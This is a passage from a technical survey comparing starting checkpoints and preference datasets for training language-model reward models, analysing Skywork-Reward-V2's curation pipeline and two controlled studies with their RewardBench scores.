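The largest improvement was on Chat Hard, where the Llama model's score rose from 67.3 to 87.3. Some of this gain may come from matching GPT-4's judgments, since GPT-4 decided the right answers for part of Chat Hard and also labeled 8,504 of the Skywork pairs. Wang and colleagues found that the Skywork Gemma model was within 2.2 points of NVIDIA's best reward model on the subsets with human labels, but led it by 11 to 19 points on those with GPT-4's labels.

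Liu and colleagues also tested seven alternatives to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the Gemma model. None beat Bradley–Terry, which scored 93.8. Six scored between 92.3 and 93.7, and the seventh, a cross-entropy loss, scored 87.6. The cross-entropy loss pushes every chosen response's score up and every rejected response's score down without comparing the two. A mediocre response may be chosen in one pair and rejected in another, so this loss can give it contradictory targets.

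Later work widely copied the project. According to Liu and colleagues, by 2025, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same starting model or very similar training data. The leaderboard therefore provides much less independent evidence about starting checkpoints than the same number of unrelated models would.

### The human and AI curation pipeline of Skywork-Reward-V2

For the second version of its reward models, Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs included text from language models. The team found the reliable labels in two stages, without having people read every pair.

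The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs and ran for eight rounds. Language models described each pair, noting its subject, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response should do. People then checked a small share of the pairs with the help of these notes, search engines and language models, and made the final decision themselves. Each round then had three steps:

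1. The team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labeled and chose the version that agreed best with the human labels.
2. For each human-labeled pair, the system looked for similar pairs in the unchecked pool. If the reward model gave the human's choice a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the system retrieved eight. Otherwise it retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up.
3. Several language models labeled the retrieved pairs by vote, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples.

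The system retrieved three similar pairs at $p = 0.69$ and only one at $p = 0.95$, so the new labels went mainly to the kinds of comparison that the reward model got wrong. The first version's rule for adversarial safety pairs was nearly the opposite, since it kept pairs that the model already got right.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human review. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model on human-verified labels only. The pipeline kept a pair if its original label matched the preference of the gold model and of either the best first-stage reward model or the language model judges. This left about 26 million pairs.

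Filtering data with reward models could reinforce the models' mistakes, so the team asked people to judge a sample. These judges agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those that the models had reversed. When two of Skywork's older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%.

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate they would have labeled roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, less than half a percent of the final dataset.

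### How much each part of the curation added

The team measured the value of curation by training reward models after each round of the first stage, on an earlier version of the data:

| Preference data | Average benchmark score at the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
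| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, and wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

More data helped little without human guidance. In the second stage, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the initial model. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

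Human annotation helped more when annotators had better tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had language models' notes, and to 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search and language models. Much of the benefit came from people and language models working together. Without those tools, people agreed with the verified labels on 81% of objective questions, compared with 93% for language models that had human-labeled examples to follow.

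### An 8-billion-parameter model at the top of RewardBench 2

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the table in the RewardBench 2 paper with 84.1. It started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as Skywork's 2024 model of the same size had, so the two models show how much preference data can change the result when the starting checkpoint stays the same. These are their scores from Malik and colleagues:

| Domain | 2024 model, about 82,000 pairs | 2025 model, 26 million pairs | Gain |
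|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.9 | 84.6 | 14.7 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 42.5 | 66.3 | 23.8 |
| Math | 62.8 | 77.6 | 14.8 |
| Safety | 93.3 | 96.7 | 3.4 |
| Focus | 96.2 | 98.4 | 2.2 |
| Ties | 74.1 | 81.2 | 7.1 |
| **Average** | **73.1** | **84.1** | **11.0** |

The training settings also changed, including the batch size and the number of passes, but the team saw no difference in final performance from the larger batches, so most of the 11 points probably come from the data. An experimental version that added reversed pairs from the discarded data scored 86.5 in Skywork's own tests.

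The gains in mathematics, factuality and instruction following complicate the skills hypothesis. A reward model can evidently gain a good deal of skill in these areas from preference pairs alone, given enough of them. An advantage that instruction tuning gives with 80,000 pairs might then disappear with 26 million. Nobody has tested this, because Skywork did not train a reward model from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data.

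Starting models still differed in score after training on the same 26 million pairs. Qwen3-8B scored 78.4, almost 6 points below the Llama model. The two differ in both pretraining and later training, so either could explain the gap. The gap was absent at smaller sizes, where Qwen3-4B scored 75.5 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 74.7. The curation may have favoured one family, since the pipeline searched for pairs that its own reward model got wrong. If that was a Llama model, the dataset would best target the weaknesses of Llama models.

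The new data also made the reward model more useful for training policies. Liu and colleagues instruction-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and then trained it by reinforcement learning with different reward models. Its average score on four chat evaluations was 33.2 after instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning with Skywork's older 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while the new reward model raised it to 40.9. The new reward model also raised the score of a Qwen2.5-7B policy, which comes from a different model family, from 40.0 to 52.3.

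### Starting checkpoints in 2026

Starting a reward model from the instruction-tuned policy is still the standard procedure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes reward models as typically starting from the SFT model.

Developers can also avoid the decision by downloading a finished reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training a language model, uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B without changes. For reinforcement learning, it takes prompts from HH-RLHF but does not use the dataset's responses or preference labels. The reward model scores the policy's own responses, and a penalty discourages long ones.

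Skywork's paper gives the sizes of its Qwen3 checkpoints but not their training stage. Qwen uses the name "Qwen3-8B" for the instruction-tuned model and "Qwen3-8B-Base" for the pretrained one, so the reward model in *Rufus-Air* probably also started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint. A team that downloads a reward model accepts its makers' choice of starting checkpoint, which will often differ from the policy's.

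## Controlled comparison on a small preference dataset

NVIDIA reported that an instruction-tuned Llama model was a better starting checkpoint than the pretrained version, but published no scores. Ahrabian and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with NVIDIA's annotations and published the scores. They trained reward models from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, from five assistant models built on it, and from 36 other chat models. On RewardBench, instruction tuning raised the score by 15.5%, and later training stages lowered it. The rise is too large to be noise, but the evidence for the later fall is much weaker.

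### Two ways of training on NVIDIA's annotations

The team trained each of its 40 chat models in two ways. For the Bradley–Terry version, it made one pass over the 6,766 training pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference in batches of 64, which is only about 106 updates. The team tried ten learning rates for each starting model, saved a checkpoint every 20 updates, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the validation pairs. This produced about 50 candidates per starting model. With only 352 validation pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.4 points, so luck probably influenced which candidate the team kept.

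The regression version learned to predict the annotators' ratings on five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. It made two passes over the ratings, again with ten learning rates per model. RewardBench needs one score per response, so the researchers combined the five predicted ratings $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_5$ into a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{a=1}^{5} w_a\, \hat{s}_a(x,y)$$

They searched a grid of weights, including negative ones, for the combination that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. The regression models therefore also used some preference data, but only to set these weights.

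The regression models scored higher than the Bradley–Terry models for 37 of the 40 starting models, with averages of about 76 and 63. But the regression models also had more training data, because the ratings cover pairs that NVIDIA filtered out of the preference dataset. They trained on roughly 20,000 rated responses, enough for about 600 updates over two passes.

Ahrabian and colleagues also saw much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached only 68.7 on RewardBench in their study, whereas NVIDIA had reached 91.5 with the same pairs and loss, starting from a 70-billion-parameter model. A low Bradley–Terry score in this study may therefore reflect an unstable training run more than the starting checkpoint.

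The comparison of training stages uses regression scores. Its figures for the Tülu checkpoints and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are identical to the team's regression results, and the team reports no Bradley–Terry score for the pretrained model. The study's evidence for instruction tuning therefore comes from models trained to predict ratings, and it may not hold for the more common Bradley–Terry loss.

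### The score after each training stage

All six starting checkpoints in the comparison descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Hermes 3, from Nous Research, went through instruction tuning and then DPO.

| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (pretrained) | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 | +15.5% |
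| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 | +11.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B (after RLVR) | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 | +10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 | +14.1% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 | +11.2% |

The 15.5% gain is relative to the starting score of 72.9, which rose 11.3 points to 84.2. The 3 to 5% drop that Ahrabian and colleagues report for the later stages is also relative, and amounts to 2.6 points after DPO and 4.0 after RLVR.

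The limited number of test pairs gives each average a standard error of a little under one point, so sampling error cannot explain a gap of 11.3 points. The result also doesn't depend on one set of instruction data. The Allen Institute for AI, Meta and Nous Research each tuned the same pretrained model in their own way, and all the resulting checkpoints beat it by at least 7 points.

Contamination could account for part of the gap. All three developers released their models after RewardBench, so their instruction data may have overlapped with its prompts. The comparison also includes only one pretrained model, and Ahrabian and colleagues do not describe the chat template they used for it. An unfamiliar template could have lowered that model's score, because it had so little data to learn from.

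### Gains by section of RewardBench

Instruction tuning raised RewardBench scores by 22 to 33% on Chat Hard and 27 to 31% on Safety across the five tuned checkpoints, but changed Chat scores by less than 2%. For Tülu 3 8B SFT, Chat Hard and Safety together account for about four fifths of the gain in the average score.

Chat had little room to improve, however, because the reward model from the pretrained checkpoint already scored 93.9. The share of errors that instruction tuning removed allows a fairer comparison between sections:

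| Section | Pretrained | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.9 | 95.3 | 1.4 | 23% |
| Chat Hard | 53.7 | 70.8 | 17.1 | 37% |
| Safety | 64.7 | 84.9 | 20.2 | 57% |
| Reasoning | 79.1 | 85.8 | 6.7 | 32% |

The differences between sections shrink on this measure, but Safety still stands out. This favours the skills hypothesis, since under the format hypothesis every subject should benefit about equally. NVIDIA's prompts came mostly from ordinary chats, so they probably included few requests like the dangerous or deceptively worded ones in RewardBench's Safety section. A reward model would then have to learn to judge refusals from something else, and instruction tuning is a likely source. This agrees with Ahrabian and colleagues' explanation, which is exposure to related examples.

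The Chat Hard result is harder to interpret. The pretrained checkpoint scored 53.7, barely better than guessing, even though the same reward model easily distinguished a strong model's responses from a weak one's in the Chat section. Many Chat pairs can be ranked correctly by writing quality alone, but rejecting Chat Hard's polished, off-target responses requires comparing them with the prompt. Learning that a response should answer the preceding prompt is part of learning the dialogue format, so the gain on Chat Hard also fits the format hypothesis.

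Reasoning improved least consistently. It rose by 8.5% after instruction tuning, but the final Tülu model and Hermes 3 both scored below the pretrained checkpoint.

### The wider comparison of 40 chat models

The rest of the study compares models that have all had instruction tuning. Ahrabian and colleagues wanted to know whether developers were right to rely so heavily on Llama. In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard started from Llama 3 models. The team sorted its 40 models, which had 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, into three size groups and compared the best model in each with a Llama model from the same group.

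| Size group | Loss | Llama model | Best model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Regression | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, 78.6 | 10.8 |
| Under 3B | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B, 69.9 | 14.3 |
| 3B to 6B | Regression | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, 80.8 | 3.1 |
| 3B to 6B | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, 70.5 | 13.6 |
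| 6B and over | Regression | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B, 88.1 | 4.9 |
| 6B and over | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, 76.1 | 7.4 |

Ahrabian and colleagues' abstract, as published at the natural language processing conference EMNLP, gives the improvement as up to 14%. The published scores show that this is a difference in points, whereas the 15.5% for instruction tuning is a relative gain. The equivalent relative gain would be about 26%. With the regression loss, which both comparisons used, switching to the best model family added 3.1 to 10.8 points and instruction tuning added 11.3.

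The size groups are also broad. The 14.3-point gain is that of a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters over a Llama model with 1.2 billion, so some of it probably comes from size. Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, which is closer in size to the Llama model, leads it by 11.0 points with the same loss. Each winner is also the best of many candidates, 21 in the largest group, which tends to overstate its advantage.

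Even so, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B finished in the top three of the whole pool with both losses. Other models' results depended heavily on the loss. Falcon3 10B came third with regression, at 85.9, but was among the bottom eight with Bradley–Terry, at 57.7. The researchers suggest that the gap between the two losses narrows for stronger models, citing the same Qwen and Gemma models as examples, but the published scores do not support a general trend within the pool. The average gap is 13 points over all 40 models, compared with 16 for Gemma 2 9B and an average of 20 for the five models with the highest regression scores.

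### Predicting a good starting model from its benchmark scores

The experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours, or more than three weeks on the team's eight-GPU server. Few developers could repeat such a search for every new model, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a way to predict which models would make good reward models. They compared the RewardBench results with the starting models' scores on 33 common benchmarks and with training statistics such as parameter count.

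Several benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.8 with reward model quality. The highest overall was for ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, with examples written to mislead language models. Most of the other correlations were statistically significant, but with 40 models a correlation $r$ needs to exceed only about 0.32 to pass the team's test, which uses

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

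with $n = 40$. The formula also assumes that the models are independent, although 11 of them come from Alibaba's Qwen series. The wide range of sizes probably raises the correlations too. A model with 9 billion parameters usually beats one with half a billion on almost any test, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly over the whole pool without agreeing about which 8-billion-parameter model is best.

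Developers mainly need to find the best few candidates, so the team also measured what it calls coverage. For a shortlist of $k$ models, coverage is the share of a benchmark's top $k$ that are also among the top $k$ reward models:

$$C(k) = \frac{|\text{top } k \text{ on the benchmark} \,\cap\, \text{top } k \text{ as reward models}|}{k}$$

If two of a benchmark's top five models are also among the five best reward models, the benchmark's coverage is 0.4. A random shortlist of five from 40 models would average 0.125. Even the most strongly correlated benchmarks had fairly low coverage for short lists, so a single benchmark is not a reliable way to choose.

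Combining several benchmarks worked better. The team fitted an elastic net, a form of linear regression that sets the weights of less useful inputs to zero. The regression kept five inputs: two coding tests (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), a test of toxic language (ToxiGen), a test of following checkable instructions (IFEval) and the number of parameters. A few inputs can be enough because benchmark scores overlap heavily. Five underlying components explained about 97% of the variation in those scores.

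For shortlists of five to ten models, the regression improved coverage by an average of 18% over the single benchmark with the highest correlation. If that means percentage points, it adds only one or two correct models per shortlist. The figure is probably also too optimistic, because the researchers used cross-validation to choose the regression's settings but then fitted it to all 40 models and appear to have measured coverage on those same models. A better test would be to predict results for models released later.

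The average prediction error was 3.2%. In the two larger size groups, the best regression-trained reward model beat the Llama model by only 3 to 5 points, so the prediction can rule out weak candidates but often cannot identify the best one.

Ahrabian and colleagues reduced the error to 1.7% by adding estimates of what each model had read during pretraining. They gave the models a million documents from five sources, including code, books and Wikipedia, and measured how much probability the models assigned to the text. A high probability suggests that a model trained on similar documents, but it can also mean that the text is easy to predict. They ran this analysis on only some of the models, and a regression with fewer models and more inputs can easily fit its own sample better without predicting new models any better.

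### Possible reasons for the drop after instruction tuning

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that DPO and RLVR lower the score because they focus on aligning the model with human preferences, which slightly damages its other abilities. This is possible, but they did not test it. It is also a little surprising, because DPO, like reward model training, uses preference pairs.

The Bradley–Terry results allow a partial check, because they include the three Tülu checkpoints and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

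| Starting checkpoint | Regression | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 84.2 | 62.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.6 | 58.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B (after RLVR) | 80.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 68.7 |

With both losses, the score fell by about 3 points after DPO. RLVR then lowered it by 1.4 points with regression and raised it by 0.2 with Bradley–Terry, so RLVR had no clear effect. The evidence against DPO is therefore stronger than the evidence against later training in general. A harmful effect from DPO alone would fit the researchers' explanation, since RLVR does not train on preferences.

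Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta also trained on preferences, fits this pattern less well. It scored only 1 point below Tülu 3 8B SFT with regression and 6.6 points above it with Bradley–Terry. Preference training evidently does not always produce a poor starting checkpoint. However, Meta's instruction data also differed, so the Llama model might have scored even higher before its preference training.

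Reasoning accounted for the largest part of the drop, falling from 85.8 to 78.5 with regression. The team found this puzzling because RLVR is meant to improve mathematics, but points out that only 31% of the Reasoning pairs are about mathematics, while the rest test code. However, Wang and colleagues note that the two subjects count equally in the section's score. The score had also already fallen by 5.7 of the 7.3 points after DPO, before RLVR began.

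Reasoning scores also vary in ways that are hard to attribute to the starting model. With regression, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 59.3 on Reasoning, while the smaller Llama 3.2 1B Instruct scored 70.2, even though the 3B model beat every Tülu checkpoint on Safety. Similarly, the larger of two Phi-3 models scored 57.0 on Reasoning and the smaller one scored 83.6. If training on this dataset can produce such reversals, a 7-point difference between two Tülu checkpoints may be partly chance. The team does not report repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show how much scores vary by chance.

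The Bradley–Terry scores for the Tülu lineage follow a different pattern. Between the SFT checkpoint and the final model, Chat rose from 65.4 to 78.5 while Chat Hard fell from 53.9 to 38.6, well below chance. A reward model that relied more on polished writing would change this way, because the more polished response is usually the better one in Chat and often the worse one in Chat Hard. DPO may have strengthened that tendency without broadly damaging the model's abilities. With regression, however, Chat fell slightly along with Chat Hard, so this explanation is also uncertain.

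The small dataset may matter more than any of these effects. A few hundred updates can undo little of what a checkpoint learned in earlier training, so one that needs more adjustment will score lower even if more training could make it just as good a reward model. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets might change how some models behave. Malik and colleagues found no drop after SFT when they trained reward models from the same Tülu checkpoints on about 350,000 pairs.

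To find out whether DPO itself causes the drop, researchers could train two copies of the SFT checkpoint for the same number of updates, one with DPO and the other with ordinary instruction tuning on the chosen responses alone. If only the DPO copy became a worse starting checkpoint across several random seeds, the comparison between chosen and rejected responses would be the likely cause. If both became worse, the additional training would be a better explanation than alignment with human preferences.

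## Controlled comparison on 350,000 preference pairs

Ahrabian and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 preference pairs, so they could not show whether instruction tuning still helps when preference data are plentiful. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several of the same checkpoints on about 50 times as many pairs. Instruction tuning still helped, but Tülu 3's supervised stage added only 3.3 points, compared with 11.3 in the smaller study.

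### The 120 training runs

Malik and colleagues used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss throughout and varied the starting checkpoint, preference data, learning rate and number of epochs. They trained on the Tülu 3 8B preference mixture (270,000 pairs) and Skywork's dataset (80,000 pairs), separately and combined.

The team did most of the early tuning on Tülu 3 8B SFT. The Allen Institute for AI also started its reward model for Tülu 3 from that model, according to *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B RM*. The team then trained from the later Tülu checkpoints, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and two models with 70 billion parameters. Finally, it added the pretrained Llama and Qwen models, which it trained only on the combined data.

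These are the RewardBench 2 scores of the best run from each smaller checkpoint on the combined data:

| Starting checkpoint | Average | Gain over the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (pretrained) | 64.9 | – |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 68.2 | 3.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 68.7 | 3.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B (after RLVR) | 68.7 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (pretrained) | 68.2 | – |
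| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 5.1 |

The 3.3-point gain for Tülu 3 8B SFT is the cleanest estimate of what instruction tuning adds, because the larger gains of the two Instruct models also include the effects of later training. Each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the Tülu gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The effects of later training stages depend on more than the type of training. Tülu's DPO and RLVR stages added almost nothing, yet Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta also trained on preferences, scored 4 points higher than any 8B Tülu checkpoint. It also slightly outscored the reward model from Tülu 3 70B SFT (72.2), although the team trained far fewer versions of the larger model. Meta's data or methods evidently helped more than Tülu's.

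Pretraining mattered about as much as Tülu's instruction tuning. The pretrained Qwen model scored 68.2, the same as the instruction-tuned Tülu model.

### Gains by domain

| Domain | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +1.3 | +2.3 | +4.8 |
| Precise Instruction Following | +2.6 | +8.2 | +8.2 |
| Math | −3.3 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Safety | +7.1 | +6.9 | −3.3 |
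| Focus | +5.7 | +7.5 | +0.6 |
| Ties | +6.5 | +22.3 | +16.5 |
| **Average** | **+3.3** | **+7.9** | **+5.1** |
| Average without Ties | +2.7 | +5.1 | +2.7 |

The uneven gains and the changes within the Tülu lineage both fit Malik and colleagues' view that abilities from post-training carry over to the reward model. From the SFT checkpoint to the final one, reward model scores rose by 3.1 points on Factuality and 3.8 on Math, but fell by 3.4 on Safety. The researchers say these three changes match the abilities of the checkpoints themselves. Scores on Focus also fell, by 4.1 points.

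Instruction tuning had no clear effect on Math scores, which is difficult to explain under the skills hypothesis. None of the three gains exceeds the standard error of a single score, about 3.6 points. Model family made a larger difference. The pretrained Qwen model led the pretrained Llama model by 7.1 points, and the reward model from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (71.6) outscored the one from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (69.9). Most of the mathematical skill that a reward model inherits may therefore come from pretraining.

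The Safety results also differ by family. Both Llama-based checkpoints gained about 7 points, but Qwen2.5 7B Instruct lost 3.3. Instruction tuning can teach a model to refuse requests it should answer as well as those it should refuse, so a loss is consistent with the skills hypothesis. Whether a checkpoint is instruction-tuned is therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge refusals.

### Calibration and the Ties domain

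Ties is the smallest domain, but it accounts for 47% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's gain and about 55% of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's. The Ties score depends on both correctness and calibration, which here means giving similar scores to equally good answers.

Any model of this size should know the colors of the rainbow, so a low score on such a prompt probably reflects uneven scoring of correct answers more than missing knowledge. This may happen because some correct answers are much more common than others in pretraining text. If a pretrained model's hidden states reflect that difference, the reward head may turn it into a difference in score. Instruction tuning could weaken this effect by teaching the model to treat many phrasings and answers as acceptable. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the published Ties scores do not separate better ranking from more even scoring.

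Uneven scores among correct answers do little harm in best-of-N selection but can distort PPO training. If a checkpoint improves the reward model's score on Ties but not on Math or Factuality, the reward model may still provide a better training signal, but it is no better at finding errors.

Ties scores also vary widely with the training data. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties with the Tülu data, 56.0 with the Skywork data and 87.6 with both. It is hard to attribute a 25-point gain from combining two datasets to skill that the starting checkpoint already had. The averages without Ties are therefore a safer measure of inherited skill, and they show gains of 2.7 to 5.1 points.

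### Learning rate and number of passes

A comparison of best runs hides how sensitive the two kinds of checkpoint are to training settings. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2* lists all six runs from the pretrained Llama model on the combined data. Its *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* lists ten from the Instruct model on the same data, including runs at every setting used for the pretrained one:

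| Learning rate | Passes | Pretrained | Instruct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 | 53.4 | 70.4 | 17.0 |
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2 | 61.1 | 72.4 | 11.3 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 | 61.0 | 72.1 (mean of three runs) | 11.1 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2 | 64.9 | 72.1 | 7.2 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 | 58.2 | 67.2 | 9.0 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 6.1 |

At each learning rate, the second pass reduced the gap by about a third. At the two lower rates, the gap narrowed because the pretrained checkpoint improved much more than the Instruct one. At the highest rate, both checkpoints got worse, but the Instruct one declined more.

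With the lightest training, one pass at the lowest learning rate, the pretrained checkpoint trailed by 27.7 points on Focus, 16.5 on Safety and 9.1 on Factuality. After two passes at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, it trailed by 8.5 on Focus and 8.0 on Safety, and led by 0.8 on Factuality. The rapid improvement on Focus supports the format hypothesis because Focus, like Chat Hard, depends on matching the response to the prompt. However, a second pass repeats the same pairs, so it is not equivalent to training on more data. The gap on Ties shrank more slowly, from 33.9 points to 20.0.

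The best pretrained run may not show the highest score the pretrained checkpoint can reach. Its score was still rising when training stopped after the second pass, and the next learning rate the team tried was almost seven times higher. The team also ran the Instruct checkpoint at $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and $4 \times 10^{-6}$. A finer search could raise the pretrained score and reduce the 7.9-point gap between the best runs.

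Chance variation between runs is another reason for caution. Three Instruct runs with the same listed settings scored from 71.7 to 72.8 on the combined data, but three others scored from 65.7 to 69.4 on the Tülu data. The second group has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, much more than the 0.7 estimated from the paper's two pairs of runs. Variation that large could easily account for the half-point difference between the Tülu checkpoints.

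Malik and colleagues also tested a third pass for Tülu 3 8B SFT. On the Tülu data, at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the average was 60.0 after one pass, 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, it fell with each additional pass, from 55.6 to 52.9 and then 49.8. The team dropped the third pass from its later experiments. Eight of its 18 best models were trained for two passes, which goes against the usual advice to stop after one. That advice may still be right for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose best run on each dataset used a single pass.

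### The effect of the preference data

Malik and colleagues trained five instruction-tuned checkpoints of about 8 billion parameters on each dataset. Averaging their published scores over the five gives:

| Domain | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.8 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 36.1 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Math | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
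| Focus | 73.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Ties | 57.6 | 59.9 | 70.3 |
| **Average** | **64.2** | **66.6** | **70.3** |

The Skywork pairs helped most with Focus and Safety, and the Tülu pairs with Factuality. Combining the datasets gave the best average for every checkpoint. Focus and Safety were slightly lower than with Skywork alone, as might be expected when Skywork's pairs make up less than a quarter of the mixture. Training on samples of the datasets reduced performance, so the larger quantity of data probably helped as well.

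The choice of data affected Factuality and Focus more than instruction tuning did. Switching from the Tülu pairs to the Skywork pairs raised Focus by 15.3 points and lowered Factuality by 10.9, whereas instruction tuning raised scores in these domains by 0.6 to 7.5. Math scores hardly changed on average, which again suggests that mathematical skill comes mainly from the starting model. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct was an exception, scoring 64.5 in Math with the Tülu data and 71.6 with either of the other two sets, so a starting checkpoint may lose some of its skill when trained on unsuitable pairs.

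These results also help explain why instruction tuning added so little to the Tülu model. Outside Ties, instruction tuning helped mostly in Safety and Focus, the two domains where the Skywork pairs are most useful. A pretrained model may already learn from the combined data much of what it would otherwise learn from instruction tuning. Testing this would require training the pretrained checkpoint on the Tülu pairs alone, which should increase its disadvantage in Safety and Focus if the explanation is right.

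### Differences from the smaller study

| | Ahrabian and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | About 20,000 rated responses | About 350,000 pairs |
| Loss | Regression | Bradley–Terry |
| Benchmark | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
| Learning rates tried for the pretrained model | Ten | Three |
| Number of passes | Two | The better of one and two |
| Tülu responses in the training data | None known | Many |
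| Gain from Tülu's SFT stage | 11.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Change from SFT to DPO | −2.6 points | +0.5 points |
| Change from SFT to the final model | −4.0 points | +0.5 points |

Instruction tuning removed 42% of the pretrained model's errors in the first study and only 9% in the second, so the different scoring scales do not explain the smaller gain.

The instruction-tuned checkpoint had advantages in similar areas in both studies, but they were much smaller after training on 350,000 pairs. In the smaller study, Safety and Chat Hard accounted for about four fifths of the gain from instruction tuning. Malik and colleagues designed the Safety and Focus domains of RewardBench 2 as improved versions of those two sections, and together these domains accounted for almost two thirds of Tülu 3 8B SFT's gain.

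The amount of preference training is the most likely reason. After one pass over the data at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, a Tülu 3 8B SFT run reached 67.9 and the pretrained run 61.0, a gap of 6.9 points. The gap between their best runs is less than half that, so the method of selecting runs also matters. Choosing the best of several runs helps most when the results vary widely, and the six pretrained runs ranged from 53.4 to 64.9.

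The comparison could be biased in favour of the Tülu checkpoints because the Tülu preference mixture includes responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT, and the institute used the same mixture to train the DPO checkpoint. In Malik and colleagues' test on 977 prompts, training on this mixture also made reward models favour Tülu's responses more.

But familiarity does not seem to improve benchmark scores much. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led Tülu 3 8B SFT by 5.9 points on the Tülu data and by 3.8 on the Skywork data. If familiarity helped much, the gap should have been smaller on the Tülu data.

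The disagreement over DPO and RLVR is also weaker than the combined results suggest. The SFT, DPO and final checkpoints scored 63.5, 62.0 and 62.5 on the Tülu data alone, and 66.7, 66.0 and 65.2 on the Skywork data alone. These small declines from SFT are in the same direction as those Ahrabian and colleagues reported. With the Skywork data, Focus fell from 93.7 to 89.3 and then to 86.3, much as Chat Hard fell in the smaller study. However, the SFT checkpoint had more tuning runs, and the differences in the averages are no larger than the variation between runs. DPO and RLVR may do some harm that more varied preference data can repair, but neither study establishes this.

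### Experiments that could separate the causes

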